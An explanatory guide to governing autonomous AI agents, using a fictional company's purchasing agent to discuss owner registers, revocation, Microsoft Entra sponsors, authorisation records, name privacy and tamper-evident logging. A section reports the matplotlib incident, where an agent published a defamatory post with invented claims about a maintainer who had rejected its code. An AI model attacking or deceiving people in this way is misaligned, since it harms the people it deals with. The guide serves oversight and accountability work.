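A lapsed LEI usually means only that the company failed to renew it. If the named person goes on leave, that shouldn't produce a successor entry, because leave is temporary. When a deputy makes a decision during that time, the approver field in the new record should give the deputy's name.

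### Four ways to deliver a change

**Periodic review** means asking someone at fixed intervals whether an entry is still right. It needs little technology but a fair amount of time. With 1,000 agents, four reviews a year and five minutes per agent, Harbour Foods would spend about 333 hours a year. If a review is missed, every agent keeps running and nobody gets a warning.

Short-lived credentials expire unless an issuer renews them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system whose credentials last for minutes, so its operator can revoke one by not reissuing it. With a ten-minute lifetime, 1,000 agents running all day would need 144,000 credentials a day. Software can easily issue that many, but if the issuer fails, every agent loses access within ten minutes.

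These credentials don't automatically keep the owner current. The issuer in Oswal and Cadeddu's design checks what the program is and where it runs, and neither changes when Okafor leaves. The issuer would keep renewing buy-7's credential for years unless Harbour Foods also made it check the register of posts.

**Status lists** publish a credential's current state separately, so the credential itself doesn't change. Each credential has a numbered position in a signed list, and the value there shows whether it is still valid. At one bit each, 1,000 credentials need 125 bytes, excluding the signature. How soon relying parties see a change depends mostly on how long they keep a downloaded copy. During an outage, they can use that copy until it expires, and then must decide whether to stop accepting the credentials.

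**Pushed change events** are messages that the personnel or security system sends as soon as something changes. They can arrive within seconds, but somebody has to connect every sender to every receiver. Schrock points out that formats such as the Security Event Token convey an event only as the issuer's assertion, so the receiver must also determine which issuers to trust. The main danger is a lost message, because the receiver keeps the old state with no sign that it is out of date.

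| Method | Typical delay | Main cost | When the service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Half the interval, about 45 days if quarterly | Staff time | Old entries remain in use |
| Short-lived credentials | Minutes | An issuer that must always be available | Agents stop when their credentials expire |
| Status list | Minutes to a day | Publishing and downloading the list | The last copy works until it expires |
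| Pushed events | Seconds to minutes | Connections between systems | The receiver may keep an old state without noticing |

Oswal and Cadeddu also describe a kill switch that their system checks at every authorisation, so a withdrawal takes effect at the agent's next action. The check must be fast because it delays every request, and they observe that operators hesitate to use a slow one. They work for Aurite AI, which built the system, and report no measurements of how well it performs.

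Refusing actions whenever a check is unavailable blocks legitimate work during an outage, so Erik P would vary the response by type of action. Financial and irreversible actions should stop. Low-impact, reversible actions may use a stored answer for a limited time, after which the system must check again. A machine in the physical world should stop its powerful movements but keep monitoring, since shutting down completely could be dangerous.

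If buy-7's gateway can't check Ruiz's key, it should hold the €18,400 payment, because an hour's delay does very little harm. It can still request a price list if it has a recent stored status for the key. An outage of the register of posts shouldn't block either action, because the record refers to the post and the auditor can later look up who held it.

For Harbour Foods, the best arrangement is probably for the personnel system to push staff changes to the register as events, with a nightly comparison of the full staff list against the register to catch lost messages. A quarterly review is still useful for checking whether the named owner actually looks after the agent, which can't be determined from a database.

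### How many agents name someone who has left

The effect of the delay is easy to estimate. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each with one owner, and 15% of owners leave each year. About 150 agents a year then lose their owner. If the company notices after 45 days on average, the number naming a departed owner at any moment is:

```
1,000 × 0.15 × 45 / 365 ≈ 18
```

With a delay of one day, it is about 0.4, which means that on most days no agent names a departed owner.

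| Method | Average delay | Agents naming a departed owner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | About 183 days | 75 |
| Quarterly review | 45 days | 18 |
| Weekly comparison, if correction takes a few more days | 7 days | 3 |
| Daily delay | 1 day | 0.4 |

The quarterly figure is based on three assumptions: departures are spread evenly over the year, so the average departure happens halfway between two reviews; people who leave own as many agents as other owners; and each review finds and immediately corrects every wrong entry. If each review misses one wrong entry in five, the average delay rises to about 68 days and the number of agents with a wrong entry rises to 28.

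The estimate excludes people who change jobs within the company. If another 10% of owners do so each year and should hand over their agents, the quarterly figure rises from 18 to 31. The actual number will also fluctuate around the average. If an employee who owns 60 agents resigns, all 60 entries go out of date on the same day.

Eighteen agents are under 2% of the total, but each may act many times. At ten actions per agent per day, the quarterly delay would produce about 67,500 records a year for which the owner lookup returned a departed employee when the action ran. A one-day delay would produce 1,500. A company that uses posts can fix these lookups by adding the correct date to the register, whereas one that copied the owner's name into each record would have to attach a correction to every affected record.

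The delay is often avoidable. Okafor presumably gave notice, so the personnel system had his last day on record weeks in advance, and Harbour Foods could have appointed Tan before he left. Dismissals and sudden illness still need a fast channel.

### The sponsor role in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra is a widely used directory of the people and programs that may use a company's systems. Its Agent ID product gives each agent an identity in the directory and requires each agent to have a named sponsor, which Microsoft defines as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle decisions. An Entra "owner" is a technical administrator, and agents don't need one. Okafor, the agent owner in this example, would be buy-7's sponsor in Entra.

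A person who creates an agent through an application becomes the agent's sponsor unless they name someone else. An application that creates agents without a signed-in user must name a sponsor. In its *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* announcement of 1 May 2026, Microsoft called sponsors "a critical attribution mechanism" because administrators use the sponsor field to find out who is responsible for an agent.

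According to Simform, a consultancy that builds agents on Microsoft's platform, Copilot Studio now creates an agent's identity as soon as someone starts building the agent, before any review. By default, the accountable person may therefore be an employee who only tried the tool briefly.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the sponsor leaves. Its governance overview states that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Its instructions for sponsor workflows, however, describe the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for employees who move or leave. The reference page for that task adds that the departing employee must have a manager in the directory.

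Deployment guidance in Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* supports the overview but warns that without the workflows, "the system transfers sponsorship, but no human is alerted". Simform, however, concludes from the operational pages that sponsorship does not transfer unless an administrator has built the workflow. It also found no documented fallback for a sponsor without a manager.

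Harbour Foods can settle this by making a test employee the sponsor of a test agent, disabling the employee's account, and checking who the sponsor is a few days later. It should repeat the test with the manager field empty. Whatever the result, it should build the workflow, because two other tasks in it notify the manager and any co-sponsors, and a manager who doesn't know about buy-7 can't look after it.

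Automatic transfer to a manager also assigns the agent by reporting line, whether or not the manager knows anything about it. After several departures, one director could sponsor hundreds of agents. It is better to treat the manager as a temporary sponsor and require a proper appointment within, say, two weeks.

A group can also keep the sponsor role filled when someone leaves. Entra accepts some kinds of group as sponsors and gives every member a sponsor's rights. But an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including five groups, and a long list leaves nobody in particular accountable. Harbour Foods could instead use a dynamic group, whose membership is based on employees' details, and define it so that only the head of procurement belongs. The group would then work much like a post. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* says a change can take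 up to 24 hours to take effect, roughly the one-day delay in the calculation above.

A sponsor can disable an agent or delete it recoverably, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable or restore it. Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could also enable agents, but a revision on 4 September removed that statement, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to the documentation. Although owners are optional, Harbour Foods should appoint one, or a mistaken click by Tan could leave buy-7 disabled until an administrator is available.

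An agent's access can also expire if nobody looks after it. Entra can grant permissions in "access packages" with an end date and remind the sponsor as the date approaches. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. This is a good outcome for an abandoned agent, but if the reminder for buy-7 goes to Okafor's closed mailbox, supplier payments could stop without warning.

In May, Microsoft staff (2026) wrote that customers manually handled periodic reviews by owners and sponsors, and that more automation would follow. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* now lists preview policies that can require regular reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, with grace periods before enforcement. Another preview policy notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The inactivity policy helps with forgotten agents but not with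 one like buy-7, which could keep paying invoices every day without a sponsor.

Entra's sponsor field shows only the current sponsor. Harbour Foods needs the history to answer the auditor's question about October, so it should copy every change into its own register before Entra's logs expire.

### Surveys of ownerless agents

There seems to be no reliable published count of agents without a current owner. The available surveys cover related problems and rely mostly on respondents' own assessments.

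Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey in which some organisations had no identifiable department responsible for deciding how agents log in. This could happen even if every agent had a sponsor, and an organisation with a responsible department could still have agents without sponsors.

A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 21% of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Agents that nobody retires are likely to outlast their owners, but the survey didn't count how many had. It also shows the problem with self-assessment, since 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year.

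In ISACA's 2026 poll of 681 European professionals, 20% could not identify who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm, and 59% didn't know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system during a security incident, according to Compare the Cloud. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, so it has less reason to exaggerate than a vendor of agent software. The accountability question covered all AI systems, not just agents, and a respondent who couldn't identify anyone may work for an organisation that has named someone. The result still suggests that many people wouldn't know whom to call.

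Harbour Foods can get a better figure from its own data by comparing its list of agents with its staff directory and counting the agents whose owner is missing, has a disabled account or has moved to another job. Commercial tools automate some of this work. Rencore's, for instance, checks for blueprints (the templates from which Entra creates agents) that have no owner.

The count also helps show whether the company's review procedure is working. If a company with 1,000 agents and 15% turnover reviews owners quarterly and finds about 18 departed owners, the reviews are working roughly as expected. If it finds 100, departed owners must be taking about 240 days on average to be replaced, so reviewers are probably confirming names without checking them.

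### Reconstructing authority at a past moment

The register shows who held a post, but an auditor may also need to know what buy-7 was allowed to do. If Harbour Foods raises its approval threshold to €20,000 on 16 November, an auditor who checks the settings in January will not see the ones that applied in October.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose authorisation transition records for this purpose. Each one contains the agent's permissions before and after a change, the event that triggered it, and the person or system responsible. They would cover first grants, extra approvals, reductions, revocations and expiry. Ruiz's approval could look like this in the draft's sample format, with invented permission names:

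```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-0412",
  "trace_id": "order-8841",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-14T09:52:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": {
    "scope": ["pay-invoices-up-to-10000-eur"]
  },
  "new_state": {
    "scope": ["pay-invoices-up-to-10000-eur", "pay-INV-20417"]
  },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "harbour-foods-staff:0192" }
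}
```

The full sequence for buy-7 might be:

| Time in 2026 | Permissions after the change | Trigger | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February, 09:00 | Invoices up to €10,000 | First grant | Ben Okafor |
| 14 October, 09:52 | The same, plus invoice INV-20417 for €18,400 | Approval | Ana Ruiz |
| 14 October, 10:00 | Invoices up to €10,000 | Approval used up | Payment gateway |
| 16 November, 08:00 | Invoices up to €20,000 | New version of the payment rule | Finance director |

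To find the permissions at a given moment, the auditor reads the new state in the last record before it. On 14 October, buy-7 could pay this one large invoice at 09:55, but not at 09:45 or 10:01, and the auditor can establish this without using the January settings.

Also storing the previous state makes some gaps visible. If only the 10:00 record were missing, the previous state in the November record wouldn't match the state in the record before it. But if all the October records were missing, the remaining ones would still match, because buy-7 had the same permissions before the approval and after its use. Numbering the records, or including each one's digest in the next, would expose both kinds of gap. Neither method reveals that someone has removed the newest record unless a copy or a log receipt exists elsewhere.

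Kühlewind and Birkholz promise reconstruction only within a "run", one recorded piece of agent work. Harbour Foods changed its payment rule between runs, so each run should begin with a record of all permissions then in force. These records need to cite exact versions of rules, as the basis of authority in an action record must. Oswal and Cadeddu extend this requirement to types of action, because a company can also redefine "pay invoice".

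Even with complete records, an agent can act after its permission is withdrawn but before the gateway receives the change. Suppose Tan withdraws buy-7's permission at 17:00 on 3 December, buy-7 pays a €6,000 invoice at 17:02, and the gateway receives the change at 17:04. The gateway correctly applied the permissions it had, but Harbour Foods had already withdrawn buy-7's. A record with only one time would make either Tan or the gateway look at fault. Recording both when Tan withdrew the permission and when the change took effect shows that the problem was the four-minute delay.

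### What later revocation does to an old record

Revoking a credential normally affects only future actions. In Schrock's design, an approval receipt still verifies even if Harbour Foods revokes the approver's key an hour after the payment, because the receipt is evidence of what was valid at the time. When an approver gets a new key, the directory closes the old entry and adds another. Verifiers still check old signatures against the entry that was valid when the approval service issued the request.

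Schrock treats past and current acceptance as separate results. An auditor in January can accept that Ruiz's October approval met the rules then in force. But nobody may use that result to authorise a new payment or to prove that the key is still good. Software that checks a receipt offline must not describe it as "currently valid", because it can't check what has happened since.

The reason for a revocation matters a great deal:

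| Why Harbour Foods revokes Ruiz's key | Effect on the October approval |
|---|---|
| She leaves or changes job | None |
| She gets a new phone | None |
| Someone steals the key in December | None, if independent evidence shows that the signature existed before the theft |
| Someone may have copied the key, but nobody knows when | Uncertain, unless independent evidence predates the earliest possible theft |
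| An administrator had entered someone else's key under her name | The approval was never hers |

A revocation entry should therefore give a reason and, for a stolen key, the earliest date on which the thief could have used it. If it gives only the date on which the company revoked the key, a relying party may trust signatures that the thief made in the weeks before anyone noticed the theft. If it gives no reason, a cautious auditor may doubt hundreds of good approvals even though the company revoked the key only because Ruiz had replaced a phone.

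The last case in the table needs a correction. The October record was already wrong when the recorder signed it, so marking the key "revoked from December" would leave a false approval on record. Harbour Foods should add a signed entry that refers to the record, explains the error and changes the approver's status to "unknown". The original must stay unchanged because it shows what the gateway relied on when it released the money.

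Revoking an agent also shouldn't destroy the information needed to read its old records. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) lists preserving evidence, along with an immediate kill switch, as part of revocation. If Harbour Foods retires buy-7 and deletes its directory entry, nobody can look up the name "buy-7". The company should disable the identity at once but keep its history, the register of posts and the old public keys for at least as long as it keeps the action records.

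## Limiting who can see the names

The action record of the €18,400 payment contains Ana Ruiz's name, her staff number and the rule under which she approves large payments. An auditor needs these details to check the approval, but a fraudster could use them to work out whom to deceive or impersonate. Harbour Foods therefore has to decide who may see which parts of the record.

### What a record can reveal

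Records of a private person's agent can be far more sensitive. In Flanagan's example of someone looking for a flight, a list of the airline websites they visited shows very little, but their instructions to an agent might show that they have a medical condition, can't spend much, and are going to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Agents that look for affordable housing, buy gifts or help a disabled person use websites leave similarly revealing records.

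Flanagan worries most about records being linked. If a customer's agent gives the same identifier to a pharmacy and a recruitment site, anyone who obtains both records can combine the information they hold about the customer.

The identifiers that help an auditor follow a task also reveal information about it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the context passed from one company to another can reveal who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. Even if a transparency log holds only a digest, the entry reveals that something happened at that time.

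Harbour Foods' trace identifier, `order-8841`, has a flaw of this kind. If a supplier received order 8841 in October and order 9141 in November, it could guess that Harbour Foods had placed about 300 orders in between. A random identifier would link the records just as well without revealing how many orders the company places.

### Authority without a name

As Flanagan points out, a service can check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, much as a cinema checks a ticket and not the buyer's name. Knowing which software is making the request doesn't help the service much either in deciding whether to allow it.

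A hotel could accept a signed credential that lets an agent spend up to €200 on one booking before Friday. If the hotel trusts the issuer, it can check the signature, limit and expiry date without knowing who will pay the issuer back. For public services, Loosemore describes much the same goal of turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can enforce, without collecting unnecessary information about the person.

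This works well as long as the agent stays within its limits and any loss is covered in advance, but not when the agent harms someone who never agreed to deal with it, because that person has no credential to check or deposit to keep.

### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

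Whoever had deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but Shambaugh had no way to find out who that was. The first useful evidence came from public activity data on GitHub, the site where the agent had submitted its code. The data showed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was running the account, but it didn't identify who had deployed it.

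Shambaugh then invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished. According to The Shamblog, the operator could prove control of the agent by sending Shambaugh a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible test because it lets someone prove they control an agent without giving their legal name.

About six days after the attack, an anonymous person published a statement on the agent's blog. Its spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes set it apart from the agent's own posts. According to The Shamblog, the person called the agent a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The person also said they had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts and switched between several model providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The Decoder's *The operator behind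 the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives the same account but relies on the same statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Shambaugh couldn't verify the story. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. He also found clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator later deleted the virtual machine and server, which probably destroyed the best remaining evidence. The February accounts don't name the operator, and it is unclear whether anyone has identified the operator since.

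The incident supports making operators traceable more strongly than it supports publishing every operator's name. Shambaugh needed someone who could stop the agent, preserve its logs and answer a legal claim. A name held by GitHub or the server company would have been enough if there had been a quick way to obtain it. These companies may have had billing details that a court could have ordered them to release, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive for a volunteer.

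### Hiding a name but keeping it recoverable

There are several ways to keep a name out of sight until someone has a good reason to see it.

**A different pseudonym for each service.** Harbour Foods can compute a code from Ruiz's staff number, the service's name and a secret key:

```
HMAC-SHA-256(secret key, "0192|supplier.example") = 4be7...
HMAC-SHA-256(secret key, "0192|bank.example")     = c813...
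```

The supplier can recognise `4be7...` as an approver it has dealt with before, but can't match that code with the bank's. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest separate identifiers of this kind for services that don't need to compare records. But pseudonyms give little protection if other fields reveal the link. The supplier and the bank could link their codes because both know about a transfer of €18,400 on 14 October.

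A record can hold a digest in place of the name, but the digest's input must include a long random value that outsiders can't guess. Without it, a computer could recover a staff number such as "0192" by trying all 10,000 four-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. The signed approval already contains such a value, so its digest is safe to share. If Harbour Foods uses Schrock's reference form and withholds the document with Ruiz's name, the approval doesn't yet count as evidence.

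**Selective disclosure.** The full record shown earlier contains Ruiz's name in plain text under the recorder's signature. Deleting the name would invalidate the signature, so the recorder has to prepare for redaction before it signs. The IETF standard SD-JWT does this as follows:

1. For each field that someone may want to hide, the recorder chooses a random value, called a salt. It computes a digest of the salt, the field's name and its content.
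2. It puts only the digests in the record and signs it.
3. Harbour Foods stores the salts and contents separately.
4. To show the supplier that the controller approved the payment, Harbour Foods sends the salts and contents for `capacity` and `decision`, but not for `name`.
5. The supplier recomputes those two digests and finds them in the signed record.

Recipients can still tell that they hold copies of the same record, because the signature and digests are identical. The platform provider also sees the name if its recorder prepares the digests. Harbour Foods can avoid this by computing the digests itself and sending only those to the recorder.

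**Encryption to a named auditor.** Harbour Foods encrypts the name with the auditor's public key. Only the auditor's private key can decrypt it, so the auditor doesn't depend on Harbour Foods to find the name. Nobody else can tell whether the encrypted field contains "Ana Ruiz" or nonsense, so the auditor should decrypt a few samples soon after the system starts. Harbour Foods also needs a plan for changing auditors, since a new firm can't read fields encrypted for the old one.

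**An identity held by a third party.** This suits consumers, who have no employer to keep a register for them:

1. An identity holder, such as a bank or platform, checks who the person is and issues a code.
2. The action record contains the code and identifies the holder.
3. Someone harmed by the agent sends the holder the record and explains why they need the name.
4. The holder compares the request with its published conditions, such as a court order.
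5. If the request qualifies, the holder releases that one name, logs the release and tells the person concerned, unless the law forbids it.

| Method | Who can unmask the person | Who could abuse this power | What the relying party loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym for each service | Whoever has the secret key, here Harbour Foods | An administrator who looks up colleagues or gives someone a new code to hide their history | The ability to recognise one person across services |
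| Digest | Anyone who has the underlying document | Harbour Foods, by withholding or destroying an awkward document | Proof of the approval until the document arrives |
| Selective disclosure | Whoever has the salt and content for the name | A large customer that demands every field, or a company that shows only the favourable ones | Whatever the hidden fields would have shown |
| Encryption to an auditor | The auditor, as well as Harbour Foods | An auditor's employee who reads names outside an audit, or a thief with the private key | The name, and any assurance that the field contains one |
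| Third-party holder | The holder | Its staff, a hacker, or a government that widens the conditions | Time and money, and perhaps the name itself if the holder refuses or closes |

Selective disclosure with an encrypted copy for the auditor is probably the best combination for Harbour Foods. The company controls what trading partners see, but it can't defeat an audit by losing the approver's name. Both organisations should require two people for any bulk unmasking and log every lookup.

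### Drone Remote ID as a precedent

The United States already uses public identifiers with restricted names for drones on a large scale. Most registered drones must broadcast a serial number, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can read the broadcast, but the owner's name and contact details are in a separate registry kept by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *DRIP Architecture* (Card, 2023) describes the IETF's design for drone identifiers, which also separates public from private registries.

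A drone user challenged the rule as constant surveillance without a warrant. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (Judge Pillard, 2022), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge because people almost always fly drones in public. The court described the serial number as a "generally anonymous identifier". It also relied on limits to unmasking. The FAA could match a broadcast to an owner, or disclose the match to police, only when this was necessary and relevant to FAA enforcement. The agency had no plans to retain the broadcasts. The court left open whether a particular use, such as revealing an operator at home, might be unlawful.

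Identifying a drone's operator has since become much easier. DroneDJ (2026) reported in March that authorised agencies could enter a serial number in DiSCVR, a new FAA tool, and get the registered operator's name and contact details within minutes. Most police forces still have to ask an intermediary, according to the FAA, and direct access requires approval and sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security. Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* describes a search in which an officer draws an area on a map and retrieves registered drones associated with it.

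These developments show how a narrow power can grow, though they don't prove misuse. The FAA says the tool's main benefit is ruling out operators who need no further investigation, so officers will presumably look up many people who have done nothing wrong. A map search can also reveal several people when the officer is interested in only one.

The privacy protections have developed more slowly. The FAA planned to let some drones broadcast a session ID instead of their permanent serial number. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification for Drone Pilots*, the agency and police could connect the session ID to the drone, but the public couldn't. In March 2025, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* still said operators may be able to choose this option "in the future".

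A registry for agents should therefore use changing pseudonyms from the start and accept a request only if it names a specific record and incident. It should also copy the FAA's warning that a search with no result doesn't prove a violation. The comparison with drones is limited because people can see an unregistered drone in the sky, whereas an unregistered agent may look like any other website visitor.

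### What data protection law adds

If Harbour Foods is subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Ruiz's name and staff number are personal data, even in a business record. Her pseudonym is too, as long as Harbour Foods can reverse it. Under the EU Court of Justice's 2025 decision in *EDPS v SRB*, the pseudonym might not be personal data for a supplier with no realistic means of identifying her.

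Harbour Foods generally shouldn't rely on Ruiz's consent, because an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely. A legal duty to keep accounts is a better ground, as is a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, though the company must weigh that interest against hers. It must also tell her what the record contains and who may receive it.

Measurements of how long she spends on each approval need particular care. Harbour Foods collects them to find out whether the approval step works. Using them to set her bonus would be a different purpose and need its own justification. In Germany, a works council would normally have a say before the company introduced such monitoring.

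The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, without setting a fixed number of years. Other laws can require the company to keep some of the data longer. National accounting rules in the EU commonly require companies to keep invoices and supporting documents for about five to ten years. Once the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems apply, companies must keep those systems' logs for at least six months. Harbour Foods could reasonably keep the signed approval for the full accounting period and delete the screen timings after the annual audit, unless a dispute is under way.

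If Ruiz leaves and asks the company to erase her name, the company can refuse while it needs the record for a legal duty or claim. After that it must be able to delete the name, which it can't do if the name is in an append-only log. The log should therefore contain only a digest made with a random value, called a salt. When the retention period ends, Harbour Foods and the auditor can delete the approval, the salts and any encrypted copies. The digest will remain, but nobody should then be able to connect it to Ruiz.

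Outsiders don't automatically have a right to employees' names. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but generally not who they were if they had acted on the bank's instructions. The exception is when someone needs the names to exercise their rights effectively, and even then the employees' rights must be taken into account.

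### Who sees what about the €18,400 invoice

| Reader | What it should see | What it doesn't normally need |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Harbour Foods' verified identity, its agent statement, the invoice and the payment | Ruiz's and Okafor's names, and the €10,000 threshold |
| Bank | The payer, payee, accounts and amount, and the digest of the approval if Harbour Foods puts it in the payment reference | The payment rule and details of the approval screen |
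| Auditor | The whole record, the signed approval, the rule and the approver directory for each payment it tests | Names in payments it isn't testing |
| Court | Whatever evidence about this payment it orders the parties to produce | Unrelated payments and their approvers |

If the supplier wants reassurance about a large order, Harbour Foods can confirm that the controller approved it but leave out her name. Corvo Freight can book the delivery without seeing the payment record.

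The bank may already know Ruiz as an authorised user of the company's account. It will need her phone number if it sends her the payment details for a second check. But it can get this information when Harbour Foods sets up the account, so each payment doesn't need to repeat it.

The auditor can begin with pseudonyms. If each approver has one stable code within Harbour Foods' records, the auditor can tell, without learning their name, that the same person approved 200 payments in three seconds each. The auditor can then identify that person and examine the signed approvals.

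Whether a court needs to see a name depends on the dispute. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a party to a construction case wanted the other side's staff register as evidence of hours worked. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to consider the interests of the people in the register, and could use measures such as pseudonyms or limits on public access. If the supplier sued Harbour Foods over a late payment, Ruiz's name would probably be irrelevant. But if Harbour Foods claimed that nobody had authorised the payment, the court would need her signed approval, including her name.

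## Securing and testing the record

An auditor who is allowed to read every name in the October record still has to decide how much to trust it. The platform provider runs buy-7's software, releases the payments and signs the records. If the provider made a mistake, it could leave the mistake out of the record, and its signature would still be valid.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) writes that when a party keeps the record of its own actions, "the witness is also the suspect". The paper compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more convincing because the manufacturer seals it and independent investigators open it.

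A self-signed record can still be evidence against the company that signed it. If Harbour Foods ran its own recorder and the record showed no approver for an €18,400 payment, the company would struggle to deny that it broke its own rule. But a company that controls the recorder also chooses which admissions to record, so a record without admissions is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Four arrangements

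Mih and colleagues accept self-signed records as a reasonable default and as useful operating data, but they don't expect such a record alone to satisfy a regulator, trading partner or insurer who distrusts the company that produced it.

**A separate recorder.** Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, split an agent system into four parts: one proposes an action, another allows or refuses it, a third carries it out, and a fourth records it. Only the part that carries out actions has the credentials to do so. At Harbour Foods, buy-7 would be able to propose a payment but not log in to the bank. The recorder must also seal its entry before the payment takes effect. In a prototype on one machine, the design added only about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task.

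Rhodes and Kang list seven assumptions behind the design's guarantees. The two that matter most for Harbour Foods are that nobody steals the recorder's key and that the recorder captures every payment. If someone in the company's finance department can also pay invoices through the bank's website, the recorder will miss those payments.

Where the recorder sits matters as much as who owns it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes approvals that can hold an action from "observe-only" arrangements, in which the evidence arrives after the action has run. If an outside firm only received a copy of the platform's event feed, its signature would prove what the platform reported, but not that the gateway had waited for Ruiz.

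Separate parties can also vouch for the facts behind an action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must collect a signed statement for each precondition from an independent source before a high-risk action can run. Each statement applies to one declared action and expires. For buy-7, the warehouse could confirm that the goods had arrived, and the system that stores suppliers' bank details could confirm the account number. The signatures would show who made these statements, but the warehouse could still have miscounted. The facts could also change between the check and the payment, so the statements should expire quickly.

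**A match with the counterparty's record.** The supplier can sign its own record of receiving €18,400 for invoice INV-20417. Mih and colleagues allow three results when a verifier compares the two parties' records. The result is "reconciled" if the fields agree and "divergent" if they don't. But if the supplier recorded the amount without VAT and the parties hadn't agreed how to convert it, the result is "indeterminate", because the difference may be innocent.

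In a companion draft on testing, Mih distinguishes mutual attestation from acknowledgement. In mutual attestation, each company signs its own account of the action. An acknowledgement shows only that the supplier received Harbour Foods' record, so it can't satisfy a policy that requires both companies' accounts.

The supplier's record is good evidence of the amount and the paying company, but the supplier doesn't know whether Ruiz approved the payment. A match therefore doesn't show that the approval was recorded correctly, which is what the auditor cares about most.

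**Registration in a transparency log.** A log receipt exposes only changes made after a record is registered, so the recorder should register each record immediately. If it registered records only on Fridays, it would have up to a week to change a record before registering it.

| Arrangement | What it adds | What still defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-signed | Detection of changes by anyone without the key | The company that controls the key |
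| Separate recorder | A witness with less reason to lie | A stolen recorder key, a payment by another route, or collusion with the recorder |
| Counterparty match | Independent evidence of what crossed between the companies | An inflated invoice that both sides agreed on, or false details about approval |
| Transparency log | Proof that this version existed by a certain time | A record that was false when registered, or one that nobody registered |

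None of the four prevents all the parties from colluding to lie. Mih and colleagues explicitly exclude collusion across all roles, and they also exclude a party refusing to record what happens in its own systems. Missing records are easier to detect for payments because the bank keeps its own list. Harbour Foods can find payments without a record by comparing each month's bank statement with its action records.

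The best arrangement for Harbour Foods is a recorder run by someone other than the platform provider, immediate registration and a monthly comparison with the bank's records. Corvo Freight's delivery bookings involve much less money, so matching its records with the carrier's is probably enough.

### Joining platform evidence to the record

Platform evidence can show whether the provider was running the software it claims to run. Sokolov's design joins this evidence to one action record using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and measurements of the software on a machine. For the October payment it would work like this:

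1. As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software and adds the measurement to a register in the TPM. Software can add to the register but can't set it back to an earlier value without a restart.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for this check only.
3. The machine computes a digest of the action's recorded outcome and gives it to the TPM with the nonce.
4. The TPM signs the register values, the digest and the nonce together. This signed statement is called a quote.
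5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the register values with those of the approved software, and confirms that the digest and nonce are the right ones.

Sokolov tried this on an emulated TPM with a simplified verifier:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved software and a new nonce | "Attested" |
| A different measurement standing in for a swapped AI model | "Contested" |
| An old quote presented in answer to a new nonce | "Expired" |
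| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The experiment shows that the steps fit together, but not that a physical chip would resist attack. A real deployment would also require trust in the chip's manufacturer.

Harbour Foods should include in the quote a digest of the whole record, including the `parties` list. The record's `result_digest` covers only the bank's reply, so if the quote contained that digest alone, someone could replace Ruiz's name and the quote would still match.

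A sound platform can still record a false name. The TPM measures software, not the data that the software receives from elsewhere, such as the name "Ana Ruiz". If an administrator had entered another person's key under staff number 0192, the approved software would copy the wrong identity into the record, and every register value would be correct. Sokolov likewise points out that a perfect result for the platform does not show whether anyone authorised the action.

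### A freshness fault in Project Veraison

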